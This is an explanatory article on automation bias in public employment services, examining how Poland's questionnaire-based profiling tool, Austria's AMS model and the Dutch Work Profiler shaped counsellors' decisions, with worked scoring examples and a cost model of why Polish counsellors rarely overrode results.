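# Automation bias in job-centre profiling: how tools called advisory shape counsellors' decisions

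## Profiling tools in job centres and what it means to call them advisory

A public employment service is the state body that registers unemployed people, pays or checks their benefits and helps them find work. In its local offices, called job centres, counsellors interview people and decide what support they get. In many countries, counsellors use a profiling tool. This software takes data about the person (age, schooling, work history and sometimes questionnaire answers), returns a score or a support category, and recommends what the job centre should offer.

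Governments usually call these tools advisory because a recommendation takes effect only when a counsellor accepts it. A counsellor who disagrees can override it by recording a different decision, but overrides can be very rare. Poland ran a national profiling tool from 2014 to 2019, and *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports official statistics showing that counsellors accepted its result in 99.4% of cases. The tool may have been right nearly every time, or counsellors may have had no time to question its results. They may also have followed the computer even when they had good reason not to, which psychologists call automation bias.

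### Why job centres profile

No employment service can afford to give everybody training courses and long conversations with a counsellor. Profiling is a way of deciding who gets them. Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven (2019), in *Statistical profiling in public employment services*, describe the aim as steering the costlier, more intensive services towards the people most at risk of long-term unemployment. The alternative may be to give places to anyone who meets a broad criterion, first come, first served. A World Bank review, *Profiling the Unemployed*, warns that this tends to produce deadweight loss, meaning money spent on people who would have found work anyway.

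High caseloads are another reason to adopt profiling tools. Austria's Court of Auditors pressed the country's employment service, the AMS, to become more efficient when the number of jobseekers was rising but the budget was not. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, reports that one stated goal of the Austrian tool was to standardise how the service distributes funding, so that a person's chance of a training place would depend less on which counsellor they met.

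The result of profiling can determine how much support a jobseeker gets. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the Austrian scheme from official documents in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. Group A holds people with a better than 66% chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months. Group C holds people with less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work within two years. Everyone else falls into group B. The AMS planned to concentrate its spending on group B, arguing that expensive programmes did little to improve the other two groups' chances of being hired. People in group A would get less help because they would probably manage without it, and people in group C would go to an outside organisation for cheaper support. Only people under 25 would keep full support whatever their group.

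A jobseeker could be placed in group C on the first day of unemployment. Allhutter and colleagues warn that this prediction becomes partly self-fulfilling if the label leads to less help and less help leads to longer unemployment. In Poland, jobseekers could not appeal against their assigned profile, and those who refused profiling lost their unemployed status and, with it, access to public healthcare.

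### Rules and predictions

An OECD policy brief distinguishes rule-based profiling, which sorts people by fixed criteria such as age or length of unemployment, from statistical profiling, which uses a model to predict labour-market disadvantage. Some countries, including Germany, rely mainly on the counsellor's judgement instead.

Rule-based tools can be very simple. A hypothetical one might put anyone over 50 who has been out of work for a year into the intensive-support group, which requires no estimation. Delobelle and colleagues classify the Polish tool, which gives answers fixed scores, as rule-based.

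The Austrian tool is statistical. Its developer, a company called Synthesis, fitted logistic regressions to the records of past jobseekers. Each characteristic carries a coefficient, and the tool adds up the coefficients that apply to a person and converts the sum *s* into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In the model that Synthesis published as an illustration, being female carries a coefficient of −0.14. Its effect is usually negligible, but it can change a person's group near a threshold. If a man's short-term chance is 68%, he is placed in group A. A woman identical to him in every other recorded respect gets about 65% and is placed in group B, where she receives more help. Near the lower threshold, the coefficient can reduce a woman's chance from 26% to 23%, which moves her from group B to group C, and she loses support.

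Synthesis reported that between 81% and 91% of the people its models placed in group C turned out to belong there, so between 9% and 19% did better than the tool predicted. The AMS also conceded that the model leaves out motivation, soft skills and social networks. It expected counsellors to make up for this, so in principle their judgement can add to the tool's prediction.

According to Allhutter and colleagues, counsellors have no way of knowing when the predictions are wrong. They can check whether someone applied a fixed rule properly, but they can't check a probability that way on the day. If a person given a 20% chance of finding a job finds one the next month, that doesn't prove the tool wrong, because one in five such people should. This makes it awkward to apply the concept of automation bias, which psychologists developed in settings where the right answer was always available.

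### Automation bias and the cockpit experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Following wrong advice is called an error of commission. For example, a counsellor might accept the tool's placement of a jobseeker in the low-support group even though the jobseeker has just described, in the interview, a serious obstacle to finding work. Missing an unflagged problem is called an error of omission. If the questionnaire never asked about debt, for instance, no warning appears and the counsellor may overlook a debt problem.

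The concept of automation bias comes from aviation psychology. Its best-known test is reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the detailed figures. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and 100 events during the session required a button press. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned them that the gauges and map were always reliable but the aid was not.

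The aid was set up to fail on some events. On six events it gave no prompt, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Asked afterwards, the students underestimated how often the aid's instructions had been right, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%.

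A less-noticed result from the same experiment is that the aided students did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided students. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Telling these students to ignore the aid would have removed the errors of commission but made their overall performance worse. Similarly, a job-centre counsellor who follows a decent tool most of the time may be showing justified agreement, which means accepting a recommendation because it is right or more likely to be right than the counsellor's own judgement.

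Professionals have made the same kind of error as students taking part in experiments for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which trained pilots received a false engine-fire message. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, though they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

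Skitka's explanations for automation bias include that people save mental effort, try less hard when a task seems to be shared, and treat the computer as an authority. The students who made more errors in her experiment were also more inclined to believe that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. This correlation among 39 people is weak evidence, but it suggests that officials may also feel less responsible for decisions that a computer proposes and they sign.

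*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which the user never looks at contrary evidence that is easy to reach, from a strong form, in which the user sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The paper also argues that errors may not be automation bias if they result from an unreasonable workload imposed by an employer. In a job centre, a counsellor who follows the tool because there is no time to check it may therefore not be showing automation bias. People sometimes make the opposite error and discount good advice after seeing the system make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

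### Discretion, and three meanings of "advisory"

Counsellors had a reputation for following their own judgement long before profiling tools existed. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), his study of officials who deal with the public face to face, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. Rules are too general to fit every case, so these officials need discretion to judge individual cases. Their decisions are in effect the policy for the citizens they deal with. Lipsky thought this unavoidable because the work demands "judgement that cannot be programmed", a phrase quoted in *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022).

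When counsellors have discretion, two people in the same position can get different treatment from different counsellors, and a counsellor's prejudices can influence the decision. Considine and colleagues describe decades of reforms meant to limit these problems, most recently through computer systems. A profiling tool is therefore supposed to make counsellors' judgement more uniform as well as inform it. These aims conflict when a counsellor often overrides the tool, because the counsellor is using it as information but making decisions less uniform.

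Calling a profiling tool "advisory" can mean three different things. It can mean that the rules give the counsellor the formal right to decide. It can mean that counsellors are able to disagree with the tool in practice, which takes time, information and some confidence that disagreeing will not bring trouble. Or it can mean that counsellors actually do disagree, as measured by the override rate, which is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the tool made a recommendation.

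The formal right is the easiest of these to grant because it needs only a sentence in a regulation. Estonia's service, for instance, gives its counsellors full discretion and trains them to use it, according to *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), a policy brief from the European research project HECAT.

Counsellors' practical ability to override a recommendation depends on their working conditions. Scott and colleagues note that counselling conversations in Austria last only ten minutes in some places. Considine and colleagues note that administrators can open client records at any time, and that officials who know this tend to keep closer to the rules. They also note that the newer tools in Portugal and Flanders are promoted as saving advisers time "in getting to know jobseekers". But counsellors would need to get to know a jobseeker to find out that the recommendation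 is wrong.

Actual disagreement with the tool is easiest to count but perhaps hardest to interpret. A perfect participant in Skitka's experiment would have rejected six instructions in the whole session, and real participants rejected about two of those six. Both figures are low, so only someone who knew which instructions were false could tell good performance from bad, and nobody in a job centre knows which of the tool's recommendations are wrong.

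### Three tools, all of them "support"

Austria, the Netherlands and Poland built their tools for different reasons, but Delobelle and colleagues observe that all three countries officially described the software as supporting counsellors in assessing jobseekers.

When Synthesis, the developer of the Austrian tool, published its concept paper in October 2018, it did not mention how counsellors would use the tool. Parliament, the ombudsman board and the equal-treatment ombud raised questions, and in its second paper, in May 2019, Synthesis called the result a "second opinion" and warned against letting it become the first. The head of the AMS expected counsellors to correct the system's weaknesses. They were also to tell clients which group the tool suggested and which factors had weighed most, and to give their reasons when they overruled it. All of this takes time, but the Court of Auditors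 had described the tool as a project to increase efficiency, and the responsible ministry hoped to save staff and resources. Allhutter and colleagues regard these demands as contradictory, and it is hard to see how a counsellor could have met both in ten minutes. The demands were never fully tested, because Austria's data protection authority blocked the national launch and the matter went to court.

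The Dutch service introduced its tool, the Work Profiler, nationwide in 2015, after government cuts left it unable to offer everyone a personal meeting. Jobseekers fill in an online questionnaire, and the tool estimates their chance of finding work within twelve months. The output gives counsellors guidance on what is holding a client back and which services might help. But Scott and colleagues describe how the tool also selects who automatically receives an appointment. The word "advisory" hardly applies at that step, because a jobseeker whom the tool does not select has no meeting with a counsellor who might disagree with it.

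Poland's stated aims were to rationalise spending and to fit services better to each person. Those aims can conflict, since fitting help to a person sometimes means spending more on them than their category allows. The counsellor could settle such conflicts case by case and could formally change the result. But Delobelle and colleagues describe the system as running almost automatically, with counsellors accepting profiles even when they knew them to be wrong.

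Blind trust in the computer does not explain that last detail. Someone who accepts a result they know is wrong may be deferring to the tool, or may have sensible reasons not to struggle with the procedure around it. What determines whether counsellors use their final say?

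## How the Polish tool turned an interview into a category

In Poland, the profiling tool added up scores from a questionnaire, and a counsellor accepted or changed the result. The government introduced profiling in 2014 as part of a wider reform of its employment services, and every job centre had to use it. Before then, the law gave priority to groups it listed as being in an especially difficult position, such as single parents and the long-term unemployed. About 90% of unemployed people belonged to at least one of these groups, but in 2011 fewer than 13 in 100 got a place on any employment programme, and counsellors largely decided who did.

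*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by the Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, lists the complaints about the old arrangement: it was opaque, it worked differently from one area to the next, and counsellors could favour the people who were easiest to place. The labour ministry promised that an algorithm would apply the same criteria everywhere. It had no direct authority over the job centres, which belong to local government, but it could influence them through software they all used. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) report learning unofficially that the ministry also had a reason it didn't advertise, which was to cope with too few staff and too little money.

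### The interview

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight of them from the job centre's records: age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, degree of disability, time out of work, and how often the person had refused help. The counsellor asked the other sixteen in an interview and entered the answers on the screen. The software gave no result until every question had an answer.

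Some of the questions sounded open-ended but had a fixed list of answers. A counsellor would ask what made it hard for the person to find work, then match the reply to a list of 23 possible reasons. Another question, about what the person could do to improve their chances, had 13 possible answers. In its handbook, the ministry told counsellors to ask these questions without showing the lists, so jobseekers didn't know what kind of answer they were supposed to give or how long it should be.

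The lists also had gaps. When the ministry piloted the questionnaire, people said they couldn't find work because they were homeless, had a criminal record, lacked connections or were unattractive. None of these reasons was on the list, and there was no option for "other", so a counsellor whose client said he was homeless had to record a different reason.

In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one counsellor in each of 190 job centres. Of these counsellors, 61% heard answers that the list didn't provide for in at least half of their interviews, and 82% reworded the questions that often. Two-thirds thought that unemployed people had trouble with some of the questions, and every counsellor helped people understand them at least some of the time. That was probably good for the conversation, but it meant that two counsellors could record different answers for the same person,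 which was the kind of variation the ministry had wanted to remove.

Jobseekers may well also have claimed to be keener on work than they were, because the counsellor asking about their motivation could strike them off the register for breaking the rules. Those who refused the interview were struck off too.

### Adding up the points

Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". Officials from the ministry and the job centres worked out the questions and first scores in discussion, and a statistician later revised them. In an early version, each answer had a letter instead of a score. The letter stood for one of the three profiles, and the most frequent letter decided the result.

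In the final version, the software counted each answer under one of two headings from the ministry's profiling regulation, which Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, quotes in a 2018 judgment. "Distance from the labour market" (*D*) covered obstacles such as poor schooling or a remote home. "Readiness to enter or return to the labour market" (*R*) covered motivation. The software added up the points under each heading, multiplied each sum by a coefficient and compared the result with fixed cut-offs:

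score = *a* × *D* + *b* × *R*

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska publish the points for many of the answers and the cut-offs for a plain total, in which *a* and *b* both equal 1. On that scale, a person with up to 22 points went into profile I, one with 23 to 59 into profile II, and one with 60 or more into profile III. The maximum was 155.

The jobseeker in this example is an invented woman of 52 who left school early and has been out of work for just over a year. This table uses the published points.

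| Question | Answer recorded | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 or over | 5 |
| Sex | Female | 1 |
| Education | Lower secondary or less | 8 |
| Foreign languages | None | 7 |
| Time out of work | 12 to 24 months | 2 |
| Place of residence | Village far from employers | 5 |
| Does she expect to find work on her own? | No, the job centre should find it | 7 |
| Main reason for registering | Health insurance | 4 |
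| Would she register if she had other insurance? | No | 4 |
| Has she prepared a CV or cover letter in the past month? | No | 4 |
| Would she work for the minimum wage? | Under certain conditions | 1 |
| Reason to work, apart from the income | Providing for herself or her family | 1 |
| When could she start? | She can't tell | 8 |
| The other eleven questions | Answers worth nothing | 0 |
| **Total** | | **57** |

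The first five rows come from the job centre's records and add up to 23 points, which rules out profile I before the counsellor has asked her anything. The interview adds 34 more, leaving her barely within profile II.

Suppose that, when the counsellor asked why she wanted to work, she said her husband kept telling her to get a job because the family needed the money. The counsellor in the example recorded this as providing for her family, which was worth 1 point. The list also included "other people expect me to work", which was worth 6. That would also be a fair summary, but it would bring her total to 62 and put her in profile III.

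The coefficients determined how much a person's attitude counted relative to their circumstances. If the first six rows of the table belong to *D* and the rest to *R*, the woman has 28 points for distance and 29 for readiness. With hypothetical coefficients of 1 for distance and 0.5 for readiness, her score would be 42.5, and the answer about her husband would add 2.5 points instead of 5. The designers would then have had to move the cut-offs.

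Some of these points are hard to defend as measures of whether someone can get a job. The woman gets 8 points for saying, in answer to two questions, that she registered for health insurance, though the law entitled her to it. Someone who wanted to work only for the income got 2 points, while someone who wanted to keep active got none. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that the scoring describes an ideal citizen, who expects little from the state and works for personal development. A person may fall well short of that ideal and still be easy to employ.

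### What each profile opened and closed

Profile II offered the most help. People in it could apply for vocational training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and grants to start a business, as well as job placement and careers advice, though the job centre might not have the money to provide them. In return, they had to cooperate, and they could lose their place on the register if they refused.

People in profile I were supposed to need little more than job offers. In "justified" cases, the law also let job centres give them some of the help meant for profile II, such as a training place or a business grant.

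People assigned profile III could not use any of the regular programmes. The law offered two substitutes, but the services that job centres bought from outside organisations reached few people, and job centres rarely ran the optional special programmes, so profile III often meant almost no help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this affected between 300,000 and 400,000 people a year. For the woman in the example, the counsellor's summary of one remark would decide whether she could apply for a training course.

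Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which checks how public bodies spend their money, concluded that the lack of support helped keep people in profile III unemployed. It also called their exclusion discriminatory. Allhutter and colleagues had feared that a lack of support would keep people in Austria's group C unemployed too.

The one real advantage of Profile III was that people in it kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, and weren't penalised for not looking. The woman in the example, who had registered for the insurance, might have been content there, but another person with the same total might have badly wanted a training course. Sixty points led to the same profile whether they came mostly from age, disability and poor schooling or mostly from answers that showed little interest in a job.

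The category could also last a long time. The profiling regulation, which the Polish social-services site ops.pl reproduces as *rozporzadzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2016), set periods of 180 days for profile I, 540 for profile II and 720 for profile III. Job centres had to contact people at least once every 60 days while carrying out their individual action plans, but a letter or an email was enough. The regulation allowed a job centre to profile a person again in some circumstances.

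### Fitting the profiles to a quota

The designers first decided that profile I should contain 20% of unemployed people, profile II 60% and profile III 20%. They then used data from a pilot with 6,605 unemployed people to look for a formula and cut-offs that would produce this split.

After five months of live profiling had produced more data, the boundaries were recalculated for a new target of 15–70–15. The ministry expected the changes to affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands. A person could give the same answers as before and be assigned a different profile. The ministry consulted neither parliament nor the public about the changes.

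It can be reasonable for a service to set cut-offs according to its budget, but the law said that a profile should reflect a person's needs, and the ministry's handbook described the groups as homogeneous. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues point out that the designers never tested whether people in the same profile had similar needs. Other classification methods group similar people first and then find out how large the groups are, whereas the Polish designers started with the group sizes. The ministry chose the cut-off of 59 points because it produced roughly the proportions it wanted. The cut-off didn't correspond to a predicted outcome, unlike Austria's 25% threshold, which refers to a chance of finding work that the developer could compare with what later happened.

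The tool did not produce those proportions for long either. *Profiling the Unemployed*, an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas with the same title as the World Bank review, gives shares of 2%, 65% and 33% for profiles I, II and III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues report similar official year-end figures for 2015 to 2019, with about 2% in profile I, 63–68% in profile II and 29–35% in profile III. Profile I was about a seventh of its planned size, while profile III, which offered the least help, was about twice as large as planned.

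The split would have stayed at 15–70–15 only if the answers that counsellors entered in later years had resembled the calibration data. Part of the difference may come from how the ministry counted. Its year-end figures cover everyone on the register on 31 December, and people with good prospects tend to leave the register sooner, so they would be under-represented even if the tool was sorting newcomers as planned. The shares alone can't show that too many people were in profile III, because nobody had established how many ought to be there. But a restriction that the ministry had planned for about one unemployed person in seven applied to about one in three.

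### How good was the tool?

For the first two years, outsiders had little chance of checking the scoring because the ministry refused to release the rules, saying that people would manipulate their answers if they knew them. The online journal *Dziennik Internautów* published a leaked copy of the questionnaire in 2014, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, won a court case in April 2016 that gave it access to the scoring. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues used these documents and the ministry's internal statistical reports in their 2021 re-analysis.

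Most statistical profiling tools predict something that anyone can later observe, such as whether a person is still unemployed after a year. The Polish designers instead treated "employment potential" as a hidden trait, much as psychologists treat intelligence, and the questionnaire as a test of it. As proof that the test was reliable, the ministry cited a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* questions,

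α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the separate questions / variance of the total)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, so alpha is zero. Alpha gets closer to 1 the more consistently people who score high on one question also score high on the others. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7, but the Polish designers accepted 0.6.

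In the pilot, the readiness scale had an alpha of only 0.395. The designers raised it above 0.7 by changing the number of points for each answer. The distance scale's alpha remained below 0.6 until December 2014, when a simulation suggested that another round of changes would bring it to 0.661. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues call this "data torture". Making the answers more consistent with one another doesn't make them a better measure of a person's chances of finding work, and the changes may explain some of the odder scores. For example, someone who spoke no foreign language got 7 points, but someone who had been unemployed for between one and two years got only 2, though long unemployment is a well-known obstacle to being hired.

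Alpha was also a poor choice because it assumes that the hidden trait causes the answers, as mathematical ability causes a pupil to solve a problem. That is plausible for some of the questions about readiness, since a person with little motivation may not bother to write a CV. It makes no sense for the questions about distance, because distance from the labour market cannot cause a woman to be 52 or to live in a remote village.

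The designers also did not allow for measurement error when they set the boundaries between categories. Any test of this sort is imprecise, so a person with 60 points may be no harder to employ than a person with 59, yet the software put them in different categories.

These are serious faults, but they don't show how often the tool put someone in the wrong profile. Age, education and time out of work do affect people's chances of finding work, so the score probably contained some useful information. The re-analysis does establish that the designers never properly tested the score's validity, that is, whether it was related to the things it ought to be related to. One of the paper's authors had worked with Panoptykon before, but the most damaging details come from the ministry's own reports.

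The Supreme Audit Office reached a similar verdict when it reviewed the employment service, finding profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in profile III. Being a woman added one point, which would matter only near a cut-off, like the coefficient in the Austrian model, but a severe disability and living in a remote place added 5 points each. An accurate tool might also have rated these groups as less likely to find work, but the greater harm came from the rule that gave the least help to the people with the most points.

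Many job centres were also dissatisfied with the tool. AlgorithmWatch reports an official evaluation in which 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. This is weaker evidence about the score itself, because staff also complained that each profile limited the kinds of help they could offer, and a job centre might object to that even if the tool sorted people perfectly.

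The government abolished profiling in 2019, after the constitutional court had ruled against part of its legal basis.

The ministry had relied on its own counsellors instead of a validity test. In one statistical report, it took the absence of mass opposition from job-centre staff as a sign that the tool was working, and in another it suggested treating counsellors' corrections as a sign that the tool had made a mistake. Counsellors had corrected only 0.58% of results in the early count. This low rate is evidence that the tool worked only if counsellors change the results they believe are wrong, and the ministry also noted in its reports that they avoided making corrections.

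## Why Polish counsellors rarely changed the result

Counsellors changed the tool's result in 0.58% of all profiling cases, according to a 2015 letter from Poland's labour ministry to the directors of job centres, cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018). The 99.4% acceptance rate that Scott and colleagues give is probably the same count, expressed as the share of results that counsellors left unchanged.

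The ministry also reported that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with the 0.58% figure, which is a share of cases, because a counsellor who changed one profile out of several hundred counts towards the 49.3%.

The caseload gives a rough idea of how evenly counsellors used the option. In 2014, the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and job centres had to profile everyone on the register as well as newcomers. Suppose that every counsellor had profiled 234 people and had the same 0.58% chance of changing each result. The average counsellor would then have made 1.4 changes, and the share who had never made one would be

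(1 − 0.0058)^234 ≈ 0.26

On these assumptions, about 74% of counsellors would have changed at least one profile. The true share was much lower, which suggests that some counsellors overrode the tool repeatedly while about half never did. The calculation is crude, because some staff had only just started and others did few interviews, but counsellors probably did not all defer to the tool to the same degree.

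Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska don't say what period the 0.58% covers. Profiling began on 27 May 2014, and the sources for their later work include a ministerial letter to directors dated 4 September 2015. If the figure comes from that letter, it covers about fifteen months at most.

The later work, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), puts corrections below 4%, which means counsellors accepted at least 96 of every 100 results. It draws on ministry evaluations that run to the third quarter of 2016. The 0.58% figure is consistent with this upper limit. Counsellors may also have become more willing to override results after the early months, when they had to work through the whole register and probably hurried an unusual number of interviews. Without the yearly rates and their denominators, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is a real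 change in behaviour.

### Five minutes for sixteen questions

The average profiling interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, according to ministry statistics from the software of all job centres. Counsellors had to ask sixteen questions, which left about 20 seconds for each. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds per question. In that time the counsellor was supposed to ask the question, explain it if necessary, listen to the reply and choose an answer from the list.

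Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions. A counsellor who saw in the records that someone had turned down several jobs might conclude that the person lacked motivation and fill in the answer. But the person might have had good reasons for refusing, and their situation might have changed since.

A short interview makes an override less likely even if the counsellor is willing to disagree with the computer. The counsellor must first learn something that the questionnaire missed or scored badly, and people don't often volunteer a debt problem or an illness in 15 seconds. Many interviews also took place in open-plan or shared offices, although the regulations required privacy, and this made people even less likely to mention such problems.

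Jobseekers were also poorly placed to object. One jobseeker the researchers interviewed had not known that the counsellor was profiling them, did not know which profile they had, and asked the researcher what the profiles were. Someone who knows so little can't point out a mistake, and because jobseekers had no right to appeal against the profile, counsellors would have heard about few mistakes later.

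It is less clear that the caseload forced counsellors to work this fast. Profiling 234 people at 5.2 minutes each takes about 20 hours. Tripling the length of every interview would have added about 40 hours across the whole caseload, or roughly one working week. That is a lot for a busy office but not obviously impossible.

The workload was uneven, though. At one understaffed job centre, shortly after the reform, interviews took about seven minutes and staff profiled 60 to 70 people a day, or about seven to eight hours of interviewing. The reform had given job centres new duties but no more staff. Some offices also had far more clients per counsellor than the average.

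Caseload figures for the same year differ widely because they count different staff. An OECD assessment of the Polish service's capacity gives 95 clients per job-centre employee in 2014 and 863 per career counsellor, a specialist adviser. The figure of 234 is the relevant one here because it refers to "client counsellors", who are responsible for helping people back to work.

### A reason to type and a warning in green

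Counsellors could accept the tool's result without explanation, but to change a profile they had to type a justification into the system. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, this requirement was one reason counsellors were reluctant to make changes, since the justification took time to write and the ministry could inspect it.

The software made counsellors aware of the inspection. When a counsellor was considering a change to a profile, it displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change they made. The wording was accurate and unthreatening, but counsellors saw no equivalent reminder when they accepted a wrong result.

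The ministry used the records for a 2014 report on counsellors' reasons for changing profiles, and in the 2015 letter it told directors how often counsellors made changes. A director who read the letter could reasonably conclude that the ministry was interested in the number. Counsellors were probably more worried about the director or another superior in their own building. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

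Fear of repercussions could have discouraged counsellors from overriding profiles even if supervisors rarely punished anyone. A changed profile stood out in the records and had the counsellor's written reason attached, while an accepted profile looked the same whether it was right or wrong.

Written reasons give an auditor something to check if a counsellor seems to be playing favourites, and having to write them may make a counsellor reconsider a change based on dislike or a stereotype. But the Polish rule required them only when counsellors disagreed with the tool, so it discouraged well-founded overrides as well as careless ones and did nothing about careless acceptance.

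The ministry's handbook gave counsellors rather narrow guidance on when to override the tool. Under this guidance, they could change the classification when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. This fits the ministry's concern that people would lie to get a better profile, but it is less help to a counsellor who believes that the client answered honestly and that the tool weighted the answers wrongly.

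### What a counsellor stood to gain

Moving a jobseeker from profile III to profile II let them apply for the regular programmes but didn't guarantee a place, so the change might bring them only stricter obligations. A counsellor who expected this had little reason to spend time on the change, even if profile III was plainly wrong.

The change could also make more work for the counsellor. In one job centre, staff met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. A counsellor there said it was a big advantage that she did not "have to take care of" people in profile III, which left her more time for those she could help. She believed that most of them had registered only for health insurance and that short, infrequent visits suited both sides.

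She may have been right about many of them. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling assistance for the unemployed person"; Flaszyńska, 2020) reports that 41% of the people who registered in the first half of 2019 gave health insurance as their main reason. Some jobseekers also found the questionnaire online and chose their answers to get into profile III, so that the job centre would leave them alone. The handbook's advice on discrepancies applied to these people, but a counsellor who followed it would have gained an unwilling client.

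Financial incentives also discouraged counsellors from changing the result. Job centres whose clients more often found work after a programme received extra funds, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. Flaszyńska writes that poorly paid staff often regarded the bonus as an extra month's salary. Staff therefore had a reason to give places to people who were likely to find work anyway, and a person whom the tool had put in profile III seemed unlikely to find work.

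Counsellors often had no need to override profile I, because the law already let them offer people in it some of profile II's services in justified cases. One senior manager told staff to use this exception for motivated clients to improve the office's results, and called it "picking raisins". A counsellor who thought someone in profile I needed a course could use the exception, and the case would not be counted as a change of profile.

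In a ministry survey in spring 2016, 287 of 327 job centres (87.8%) said that the law assigned the wrong kinds of help to the profiles, and 54.1% found the system too inflexible. It seems odd that offices with these complaints so rarely used the option to change a profile.

Flaszyńska thinks counsellors rarely changed the result because their training had not made clear enough that the tool was meant to help them assess a client, not to replace their judgement. As evidence, she cites the common complaint that a counsellor could not offer some form of help because the profile did not allow it, even though the counsellor had assigned that profile and could have changed it. In her view, many staff also treated profiling as a bureaucratic duty and had little preparation for interviewing difficult clients, so they concentrated on getting through the questions.

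This is plausible, but the complaint doesn't prove that counsellors misunderstood their powers. Take a man with poor health and no qualifications whom the tool puts in profile III. His counsellor may agree that he is far from the labour market and still think that he should have a training place. The tool has described him correctly, but she objects to the law that gives people in this profile so little help. To get him the place, she would have to record a profile that she considers false and invent a reason for it. Counsellors may have left some profiles unchanged for this reason.

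### Comparing the costs

These causes can be put together in a simple comparison. A counsellor has reason to override when the expected benefit is greater than the added time plus the expected cost of being questioned:

*p* × *b* > *t* + *q* × *k*

Here *p* is how likely the counsellor thinks it is that the profile is wrong, and *b* is how much correcting a wrong profile is worth to her. The time needed to write the reason is *t*, the chance that someone will question the change is *q*, and the trouble that being questioned would cause her is *k*. *b*, *t* and *k* are all measured in minutes of her working time, so *b* = 20 means that she would give up 20 minutes to correct a wrong profile. Accepting the result takes her no time and causes her no trouble.

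Suppose writing the reason takes three minutes, which lengthens a 5.2-minute interview by 58% and a four-minute one by 75%. Suppose also that answering a supervisor's questions would take an hour, including finding the file and worrying about it, and that the counsellor sees a 1 in 20 chance of this happening. That adds another three minutes on average. An override now takes an expected six minutes, so she will make it only if she thinks the profile is more than 30% likely to be wrong (6 ÷ 20).

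The table shows how this threshold moves. All of its numbers are invented for illustration.

| What the counsellor expects | Writing the reason | Expected cost of questions | Worth of a correction | How sure she must be that the profile is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ask about the change | 3 min | 0 min | 20 min | More than 15% |
| A 1 in 20 chance of questions | 3 min | 3 min | 20 min | More than 30% |
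| A 1 in 5 chance of questions | 3 min | 12 min | 20 min | More than 75% |
| A 1 in 20 chance of questions, and no training places left | 3 min | 3 min | 5 min | She never overrides |

The green warning could move a counsellor from the second row to the third without any change in how often supervisors actually asked questions. In the last row she accepts the result even when she is certain it is wrong, because correcting it would take six minutes and is worth only five to her. So a counsellor with no faith in the computer could come to behave as Delobelle and colleagues describe, accepting profiles she knew were wrong.

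The comparison also suggests that typing time was not the main obstacle. If staff at the office that profiled at least 60 people a day had changed one result in ten, they would have spent 18 minutes a day writing reasons, on top of seven hours of interviews. At the rate in the ministry's count, they would have changed about one result every three days. Saving 18 minutes, shared among the staff, is too small a benefit to explain so large a difference. Lack of time probably had more effect earlier, by preventing counsellors from finding out that a result was wrong.

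Counsellors don't do this calculation with a jobseeker sitting in front of them. A counsellor who has found a few overrides more trouble than they were worth may stop considering them. The habit would then persist even when an override would bring a large benefit, and to an observer it would look much like automation bias.

### Context and cognition

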